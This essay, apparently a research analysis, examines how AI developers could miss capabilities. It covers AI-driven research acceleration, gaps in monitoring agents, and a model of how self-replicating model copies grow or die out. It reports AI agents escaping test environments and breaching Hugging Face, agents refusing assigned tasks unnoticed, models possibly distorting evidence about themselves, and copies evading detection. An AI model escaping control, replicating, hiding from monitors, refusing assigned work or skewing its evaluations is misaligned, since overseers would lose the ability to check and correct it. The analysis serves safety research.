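That is the uplift needed to double the pace initially. Maintaining the doubled pace takes a growing uplift, because faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Cotra guesses that after several months at this pace, Anthropic's labour uplift is about 10, though it could be substantially higher or lower. Staff informally report about 12. An uplift of 10 is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, and Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

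The most important assumption is the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives labour a weight of 0.55 but describes anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The required uplift varies greatly across that range.

| Assumption about labour | Labour uplift for software progress 2× as fast | 3× as fast |
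|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, weight 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |
| Cobb-Douglas, weight 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| Cobb-Douglas, weight 0.3 | 10× | 39× |
| Complements (σ = 0.5), weight 0.5 | unattainable | unattainable |

The measured acceleration matters less. Lorica reports that the estimate falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. If software supplied half of normal progress and Cotra's other assumptions stayed the same, the labour uplift at the start would be about 3.

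Under the assumptions in the complements row (a σ of 0.5 and equal weights for labour and chips), AI assistance alone could not have made software advance two and a half times as fast, however much it helped. So if AI assistance did cause most of the doubling at Anthropic, chips can't yet be limiting research as tightly as that row implies.

Tadepalli disputes the premise, arguing that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because they would otherwise have to wait for results. If Anthropic increased its research computing power in proportion to its labour uplift, AI assistance accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Cotra's squaring would then be unnecessary, because software would advance two and a half times as fast with two and a half times as much labour and research computing power. Ruling out growth in training computing power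 does not answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about research computing power.

Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the evidence that might settle the question isn't public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if Tadepalli is right, the extra chips were worth having because AI had produced more ideas to test, so part of their effect is still due to AI. A company also can't keep giving experiments more chips indefinitely. If experiments already use 90% of its research computing power, as at OpenAI in 2024, further chips have to be bought or taken from serving customers.

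These assumptions alone can cause a miss. Redwood Research calculates that doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3. By its account, the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic's own estimate in April 2026 implied about 40, ten times the uplift its staff reported, and Redwood Research was very sceptical of it. A company with a labour uplift of 10 would have more than doubled its progress on Redwood Research's figure, but would have only a quarter of the uplift it needed on Anthropic's. Even if it measured its researchers' productivity perfectly, it could wrongly conclude that its progress had not yet doubled, because it had overestimated how much the shortage of chips was holding them back.

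### Will the bottleneck hold?

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode hosted by Patel (2026). Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the 2024 survey of ways to estimate the growth equation, gives a 10–20% chance that a runaway acceleration in software will happen within three years. Kokotajlo, who is at the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%.

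Erdil questions how far the loop can go on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. To fit ten years of progress into about six months, AI would have to keep finding ways to use the same resources much more efficiently, with gains of many orders of magnitude before the loop stalled. Erdil does not think the evidence is strong enough to give that a high probability.

Kokotajlo starts from how close companies seem to be to automating AI research, and thinks full automation in 2027 is slightly more likely than not. Kokotajlo expects full automation to accelerate progress, probably by a lot, and expects the faster research to remove present limitations that Erdil sees as fixed, such as the large amount of data that models need to learn. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between them,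 putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

The evidence from Anthropic favours Kokotajlo in the short run. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The Anthropic evidence is much less informative about Erdil's claim, because a company can double its pace long before it reaches a limit several orders of magnitude away. Redwood Research trusts its own formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, and says labour and chips might behave much more like complements beyond that. Kokotajlo and Erdil could therefore both be partly right, if little slows the loop at first and a shortage of chips stops it later.

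### A bounded head start

A bottleneck that holds would change the kind of harm a miss does. Suppose that AI can at most double research effort, as with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, while staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. Software progress speeds up at first. Then the easy ideas run out sooner, and the growth rate drifts back to where it was. The company keeps a lead over where it would have been, but the lead stops growing. In the growth equation, its final size is:

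*head start = returns ratio × number of doublings of research effort × doubling time of software quality*

If the returns ratio is 1.25, effort doubles once, and software quality doubles every six months, a company that missed the capability would end up with software 1.25 × 1 × 6 = 7.5 months ahead of what it expected. If σ were 0.2, this head start would be less than two months.

A head start of several months can still do serious damage, but waiting another year to discover the mistake would add little to it.

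A runaway case can account for most of the expected error even if it is unlikely. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance, Erdil's lowest figure, that the pace doubles every six months, which would leave the company off by 106 months after two years. If the other 90% goes to the 7.5-month head start, the expected error is 10.6 + 6.75, or about 17 months, and more than half of it comes from the runaway case. Someone who mostly agrees with Erdil that the bottleneck will hold would still have reason to worry mainly about what happens if it doesn't.

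The limit also rises as companies buy more chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year with no extra labour. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research effort would be about five times as high. Better AI also earns companies more money to spend on chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software. However, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

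The effects of a missed capability could appear all at once when new chips arrive, because some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either software quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then raise software quality to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better software. When a new data centre raises computing power to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. Without the AI researchers' work, it would have reached only 1,000.

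A company in this position could wrongly conclude that its AI researchers were achieving little, because its models had barely improved. The mistake would do almost no harm until the data centre opened. If the company recognised the capability before then, it could delay the next large training run or hold back chips from research, which is the kind of restriction Tadepalli wants regulators to consider. Such a restriction would work better the more tightly chips limit progress, but a company that had missed the capability would have no reason to impose one.

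## How could a miss weaken the oversight meant to correct it?

Developers decide how closely to check a model partly by what they believe it can do, so missing one capability can make another miss more likely. The next round of checks may therefore fail to correct the error before it does lasting harm. Much of this could happen even if a shortage of chips kept research from speeding up.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking a model's code for errors. They call the shortfall the oversight gap:

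*oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved*

AI research automation can change both how much oversight a company needs and how much it has. Models that produce more code and experiments give people more to check, while models that make fewer mistakes, or help with the checking, reduce the shortfall. A company that misses a capability also misjudges how much oversight it needs. Suppose it assigns one reviewer to every ten AI agents because its last assessment found that they could do only routine work. If the agents can redesign a training run, one reviewer may be far too few, but the company would still conclude from its assessment that it has enough oversight.

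### Safeguards that wait for a finding

Anthropic plans to keep development logs once a model crosses its AI research threshold, and to have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. The logs would also help investigators work out what an underestimated model had been doing. If a miss delays the logging, investigators may never be able to fully reconstruct what happened before it began.

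A miss can also keep outside reviewers away. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers then receive a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. This rule is better at correcting false alarms than misses, because the guarantee doesn't apply when the company wrongly places a model below the threshold. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review in that case.

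Anthropic has sought reviews that this rule did not require. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR relied heavily on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Outsiders can evidently find weaknesses in a negative finding if a company invites them to look, but under this agreement Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

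Even a correct finding doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will work. The news article *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic left its filters against biological weapons switched off for 11 months in one channel, which carried 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a news item carried by Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Some of the harm that follows a miss therefore can't be blamed on it, because failures like this would have caused that harm even after a correct finding.

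### Evidence that comes from the models

Each new finding depends on code, test results and logs, and AI now produces or checks much of them. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase and an automated Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes before they were merged. Toner and colleagues describe developers using language models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and help with safety training.

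Estimates of how much research AI does can themselves depend on AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's part in its research, the oversight of its agents and its use of computing power. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how the company had carried out a sample of research tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. The estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August therefore depends on Claude's judgement.

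Using a model to grade tests can hide a capability without any deception. If the grader doesn't recognise an unusual solution as correct, it will give a low score to every model that finds it. Using the same grader again will repeat the mistake, and a second grader with similar training may make it too.

Models could also deliberately manipulate the risk analysis, so Anthropic wants assessors to consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" and to apply very high standards of evidence. But Anthropic attaches this advice to the AI research threshold, so a company that had missed the capability could keep using its ordinary standards when it needed stricter ones. Some scrutiny would continue, because Anthropic's policy has a separate entry for sabotage by AI systems, which can apply at lower levels of ability.

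Outside investigators face the same difficulty. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents took part in a hack. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, and 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board they had set up without permission. METR's small team had to use AI to read this material, which cost roughly $400,000, and still had doubts at the end about whether the AI had described the agents' conduct accurately.

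Assessments that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same errors. Suppose a company assesses a model three times, and each assessment has a 20% chance of missing a capability. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose each miss leaves the company with weaker safeguards and more evidence from the underestimated model, so the chance of a miss rises to 40% the second time and 60% the third. The chance of three misses is then 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 4.8%, which is six times as high. Oversight could keep getting worse this way, with each miss making the next more likely, even if the model stayed the same. These percentages are invented, and Anthropic's published measurements don't show how much one miss raises the chance of another.

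### Less time and attention for each decision

Reviewers also have less time when new models arrive faster. METR began its official review of the finding on Opus 4.6 on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions on 27 April. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. An analysis of that release, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, estimates that the best Claude score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about eight points in the two months between the models, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. A seven-week review could be right about the model it examined but come too late to inform decisions about the company's best one.

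The amount of work to review has also grown. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, cites figures from Anthropic's engineers showing that they merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention now limits what the company can do with its agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled again. Employees have built tools to keep track of the agents in response, so they increasingly see a selection or summary of the work.

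Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much people see.

| What Anthropic measured | Period and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | August 2026: hours worked by interactive AI agents, compared with employees' hours | 6 to 1 |
| Checks before an action takes effect | August 2026: analysis of more than a billion agent decisions | The monitor blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000 |
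| Checks after the work is done | Weekly: automated analysis of completed actions | The system flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a person |

People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Most flagged transcripts may be harmless, so this could be enough if the system ranks them well. But the ranking depends on what the company has taught the system to look for, and transcripts that show an ability the company doesn't know about are unlikely to rank high.

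The low rate of blocked actions could mean that Claude's agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor fails to recognise some of what they try. To tell which, Anthropic would also need to know how many dangerous actions got through. It could estimate this by planting known examples or by tracing later problems back to the actions that caused them. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies look back in this way at how well their oversight worked, though they expect this to take more effort than the other measures of oversight they propose.

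An incident at Anthropic shows how a change in behaviour can go undetected. Claude agents refused to do parts of a task researchers had given them, and according to Webull nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The refusals may have been harmless and the delay was short, but at September's rate Anthropic would merge about 90,000 code changes in three days.

Anthropic also measured how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. The company chose this measure partly because outsiders can verify computing power more easily than most other research inputs, as Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the split is a poor guide to total effort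 on safety. A single week also can't show a trend, and a large training run that week could make the figures unusual.

A trend would be more informative, because safety research may not speed up as much as other AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in safety is harder to measure, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour. If AI doubles the pace of capability research and leaves safety research unchanged, the methods for checking each new model will fall behind even if the company keeps spending the same share of its computing power on them.

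### What outsiders learn, and when

People outside the company could sometimes correct its mistakes, but they can't test a model without access to it. Toner and colleagues expect faster research to widen the gap between the best systems inside companies and those available to the public. Suppose a company always uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. If the pace of progress doubles, the public is still three months behind, but the company makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six.

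Restricting a model to internal use also removes evidence from outside users, which helped METR in its review of Opus 4.6. If thousands of outside users try hard to get the most out of a model for months and nobody automates a research field with it, that is some reason to think it can't. For a model that only employees use, METR would have to rely much more on what the company chose to share.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from sabotage or automated research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so they never begin if it misses the capability. As one protection against this, the policy automatically counts a model that the company is deploying for large-scale,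 fully autonomous research. A missed model that does most of the research under light human direction would not meet that condition, and outsiders might learn nothing about it until its release.

Anthropic said in September that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published measurements. Such evaluators could catch a miss long before the public could. Other outsiders would still depend on what the company let the evaluators publish, as they did with METR's heavily redacted assessment in November.

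### Can oversight keep up anyway?

Companies can strengthen monitoring without first finding that a model is dangerous. After Claude agents gained access to live systems during tests, Anthropic reduced employees' standing access to systems containing model weights and customer data, blocked its computing clusters from sending data out by default, and expanded its monitoring. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the company had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier effort. These measures would restrict a model equally whether or not Anthropic had underestimated its abilities. This is a strong reply to the worry that safeguards are added only after a model is found to be dangerous, but it works best when a missed capability causes a visible incident, and a model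 that became better at research unnoticed might not cause one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tying oversight to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would set common limits based partly on this measure and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Oversight would then have to improve before models became more capable, regardless of what tests for dangerous abilities had found. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a limit based on loss alone while its models became much better at research.

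AI can also do some of the checking, and it catches errors that people miss. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website before they reached users. Chan and colleagues add that AI agents leave detailed logs, and that a company can monitor them continuously in ways that would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. A company that underestimates its model may therefore fail to use it as a reviewer and lose some of the oversight it could have had.

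Automated checks still create work for people. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which GPT-5 detected about 98% of cases where agents had cheated on the scoring of a task. It also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases, so about three in five alerts were mistaken. Better auditors may reduce the work of checking alerts, but Anthropic's reviewer and GPT-5 were both looking for known kinds of error, which is easier than noticing that a model has acquired an ability nobody expected.

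Finally, a model that could distort the evidence about itself might have no inclination to do so, which is a good reason not to treat every capable model as a saboteur. But late logging, shared blind spots, overworked reviewers and secrecy can weaken oversight even if the model has no bad motives. Developers also need oversight to find out what a model is inclined to do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who tested leading models for the UK's AI Security Institute before release, found that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected. If that continues, a clean monitoring record will give developers less reason to trust a model whose abilities they have misjudged.

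## Does the harm from undetected autonomous replication stay bounded?

A company's logs, monitors and reviewers cover only the systems it controls. If a model copied itself onto outside servers, most of these safeguards would not cover the copies, and the harm would depend on how many were running, what they were doing and how long they lasted. Their number could fall to zero, level off or keep growing.

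In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR (2023) count a system as capable of autonomous replication if it can make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. They warn that the risk from such a system would be much harder to limit, because it might have "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". These numbers are a possibility to plan for rather than a forecast. The copies could pay for more computing power, train better successors, or commit ordinary crimes such as blackmail on a huge scale.

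### What the copies need

An independent copy of a model first needs the model's weights. A program that sends its requests to a developer's server stops working when the developer turns off the server. For a closed model, someone would have to steal or leak the weights, or the model would have to take them itself. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately leave this step out of their definition, so that a finding of "not capable" would still be reassuring after a theft. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In December 2025, open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. If that gap persists, good security at the leading companies delays the problem by months.

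The copies also need computing power, which they must either steal or pay to rent. Finally, a population of copies lasts only if it replaces those it loses when hosting companies close suspicious accounts, banks freeze payments, and owners wipe hijacked machines.

A simple equation combines these requirements:

*change in the number of copies each month = bN(1 − N/K) − dN*

- **N** is the number of copies running.
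- **b** is the number of new copies each copy starts per month while resources are plentiful.
- **d** is the share of copies that people shut down each month.
- **K** is the ceiling, the number of copies at which the available hardware, or the money to pay for it, runs out.

While N is small, the population grows at a rate of b − d. If b is larger than d, the number of copies rises and then levels off at K(1 − d/b). If d is larger, the copies die out no matter how much hardware is available.

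### When copies earn more than their rent

Suppose a copy rents a chip for $2,000 a month and earns $3,000. It has $1,000 a month left over, and starting another copy costs $4,000 in deposits and set-up. Every four copies can then pay for one new copy a month, so b is 0.25.

Now suppose the copy earns only $1,500 a month, $500 less than it costs to run. It can't pay for any new copies. If 100 such copies started with $300,000 in stolen money, they would run out in six months even if nobody shut any down. A larger theft would keep them running longer, but they would have to keep stealing to survive.

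Legal work might not pay a copy much more than the rent on its chip. If the copy runs on an open-weight model, its customers could rent a chip and run the same model themselves, so they have little reason to pay much more than that. Crime could pay better, but the total income available from it is limited. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a rough estimate that all ransomware gangs together collect about $600 million a year. At $24,000 a year per copy, that would pay the rent for 25,000 copies if they took the entire business from human criminals.

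The available hardware could support far more copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years, most of them with enough memory to run a capable model on a single chip. A million copies would need only 5–7% of those chips. But renting them would cost $24 billion a year, 40 times the estimated ransomware income, so self-funding copies would probably run out of money long before they ran out of chips.

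The table starts with 100 profitable copies, a b of 0.25 and a ceiling of 25,000. Only the shutdown rate varies.

| Copies shut down each month | New copies each one starts before shutdown | After 12 months | After 24 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 | 1,150 | 9,400 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 520 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 54 | 29 | none |

These inputs are invented, but they show that profitable copies can still die out, and that total harm can keep growing even if the number of copies is limited. If 15,000 copies committed fraud for years, total losses would rise at a steady rate until someone shut the copies down.

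### What the early tests found

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from 2023 models and gave them 12 tasks, all of which they considered easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest. METR concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate, but that its tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University reached a more alarming conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They told each model to replicate itself on the machine it was running on, and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Both were weaker than the models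 OpenAI and Google had recently rated as low risk for replication.

The team then extended the test to 32 systems. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of them made a working copy of themselves on a target device at least once in ten trials. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion.

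The Fudan results show that a company can underestimate a model by testing it with a weak agent program, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. The team's program made the model plan three steps ahead and examine what was still missing. The team argues that the companies published too little about their own programs for anyone to repeat their tests. But the Fudan task was much narrower than surviving in the real world. The models had the files they needed and a machine to put them on. They didn't have to earn money to rent hardware, and nobody was trying to shut them down. The experiments show that b in the equation can be above zero when hardware is free, but they don't estimate d.

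RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, breaks the problem into more parts: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that banks require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

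The AI Security Institute thought models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four required stages would succeed about 13% of the time, but if it could retry without consequences, it would need only about eight attempts on average. Failures protect people mainly when they use up money or raise an alarm. The institute adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

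Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed both lines of work in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the larger Fudan study as weak evidence that models could replicate and the RepliBench study as weak evidence that they could not. They judged the evidence overall to be "Speculative" because the two studies conflicted and neither showed a model replicating without help through a realistic series of obstacles. They noted that the evidence came from models released up to mid-2025, and they suspected that responsible researchers may never be able to make such tests fully realistic. A conclusive test would require releasing a model that might replicate, so some risk of missing the capability will probably remain however good the tests become.

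### What evaluators say in 2026

In 2025, replication seemed to require much more ability than models had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes, whereas replication was thought to need a time horizon of weeks.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models could replicate in a cruder way, by spreading across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to do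 the same by the end of 2026.

Running on hijacked devices would remove two of the limits in the earlier calculation. Copies would pay no rent, so they could spread without earning anything, and the number of data-centre chips would no longer limit how many could run. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double within days. If it doubled every five days, it would grow by about 15% a day, and defenders would have to disable copies at the same rate to keep the number steady.

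This forecast warrants caution. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that the researchers removed some security steps from their tests. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems, and programs that copy themselves between computers are much older than language models. According to Zhou and Freeman, AI adds the ability to work out how to use an unfamiliar device. A 9-billion-parameter model managed to run on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. But a model small enough for a television box is much less capable than the best models, so each copy could probably do less damage.

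Evaluators of the most capable models are concerned instead with harm that starts inside AI companies. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists stealing its own weights and operating independently as one of six main ways the model could cause serious harm. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without their developer's permission. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

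### Why the harm might stay bounded

Finite hardware and limited earnings cap the number of copies at any one time, and that number could fall as the model becomes outdated. A copy of a fixed model has to compete with newer models that do the same work better or more cheaply. If this competition halved its earnings every year, the copy that began at $3,000 a month would earn less than its $2,000 rent after about seven months. It would last longer if cheaper chips lowered the rent.

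Copies could escape this by switching to newer open weights. They would then stay a few months behind the best closed models instead of falling further back each year. The original model would technically no longer be replicating, but this would make little difference to the victims.

Training their own successors would be harder. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can reproduce and evolve, but that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large one to reproduce by teaching a new model. A shortage of computing power for experiments also limits AI companies, and copies running on scattered, rented chips would have far less computing power than those companies.

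Defenders can act against many copies at once. A hosting company that learns to recognise one copy can search all its accounts for others, and a software update can protect thousands of devices from further spread. These measures raise d and lower b at the same time, and identical copies are especially vulnerable to them because what works against one should work against all.

### Why it might compound

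A population that can pay for its own growth compounds for as long as b is above d, since more copies can start more new ones each month. This growth is also hard to reverse, because a developer can't recall copies running on other people's machines the way it can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that every copy has to be disabled. If defenders removed 99% of a population of 10,000 and then stopped looking, the remaining 100 could start replicating again.

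Incomplete removal could also leave behind the copies that are hardest to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies that evade detection or earn money more effectively would replace the others. Suppose that defenders shut down 30% of ordinary copies each month, but that one copy in 100 hides in a way that cuts the monthly shutdown rate to 10% for itself and its descendants. With a b of 0.25, the total falls from 100 to about 52 over 19 months, so the defenders appear to be winning. After two years, half of the remaining copies descend from that one copy, and the total is growing again.

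This kind of selection requires differences between copies, and Hintze found that evolving models tend to make fewer copying errors. A language model could reduce its error rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. But two copies with identical weights can still differ in their instructions, their hosts and the notes they keep about what has worked.

Research by the copies could speed up growth further. AI would then be improving AI outside any company, although with much less computing power. Even if this research didn't produce a better model, a cheaper way of running the existing one would lower the rent per copy, which would raise both b and the ceiling that earnings impose.

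Whether the harm stays bounded therefore depends mainly on the assumption that people shut copies down faster than the copies can replace themselves. In the model, the copies spread when b divided by d is above 1. This ratio corresponds to the number of people each patient infects, which epidemiologists estimate for a disease. A high ceiling and large profits don't matter if people shut the copies down before they can spread towards the ceiling or spend the money.

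A false negative could do its damage by keeping d low while the population is small and easiest to remove. If tests have led developers, hosting companies and governments to believe that no model can replicate, they have less reason to look for copies. The extent of the harm then depends on whether removal can catch up later. With a b of 0.25, raising the shutdown rate from 2% to 30% a month would still make the population shrink, and the harm would be large but limited. If the copies had become so widespread or well hidden by then that nobody could remove more than 10% a month, the population would persist, even though earlier removal could have contained it.

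### How quickly people noticed the 2026 incidents

In mid-2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their test environments. These cases are weak evidence of whether models can support themselves, because the agents were in tests or training that people had set up. But they give some idea of how far unauthorised activity can spread before anyone responds.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) summarises METR's finding that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), the models also entered four other platforms.

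METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI identified the agent as its own five days later, according to the security firm ElcomSoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. About two weeks passed between the start of the period METR studied and the public identification of the model. A population that doubled every five days would have grown about sevenfold in that time.

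Another case took longer to become public. Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. They were active on one of these by 26 May, but the public learned of it only in early September, when outside researchers published their findings. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

Other disclosures quickly followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reported three past incidents and Meta one, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. In early August, the AI Security Institute disclosed harmful activity by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests, and OpenAI reported another incident the same day, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The timing suggests that the first case prompted organisations to recheck old records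 or to publish what they already knew. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats standards for monitoring and disclosure as open questions.

These delays may be shorter than the typical delay, because incidents that nobody has noticed can't appear in the record. The developers also had records of what their agents had done and could stop the tests, advantages they would lose if a model replicated elsewhere. After the same delay, the search for independent copies would only be starting.

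### Why OpenAI stopped tracking replication

OpenAI used to assess replication as part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it split that category into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the capability must be measurable, the harm must be severe enough, the danger must involve something people could not already do without advanced AI, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that self-improvement posed a distinct, plausible and new risk that might be impossible to remedy. It did not say which criteria replication failed to meet, only that its account of the harm from replication was not yet mature.

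OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, each successful attack costs its victim nearly five times what the criminals collect, so $600 million in ransoms would correspond to about $3 billion in damage. Even if AI copies took over the whole ransomware business, the yearly damage would be less than a fiftieth of $200 billion. A population limited by criminal income would have to do something much worse than ransomware to meet OpenAI's definition.

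OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes harm that depends on abilities OpenAI tracks separately. If a model spread by breaking into computers, much of the danger would come under cybersecurity, which has its own thresholds. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it can hide the effect of combining replication with hacking. A cyberattack that defenders could normally contain becomes harder to remedy if the attacker can keep copying itself.

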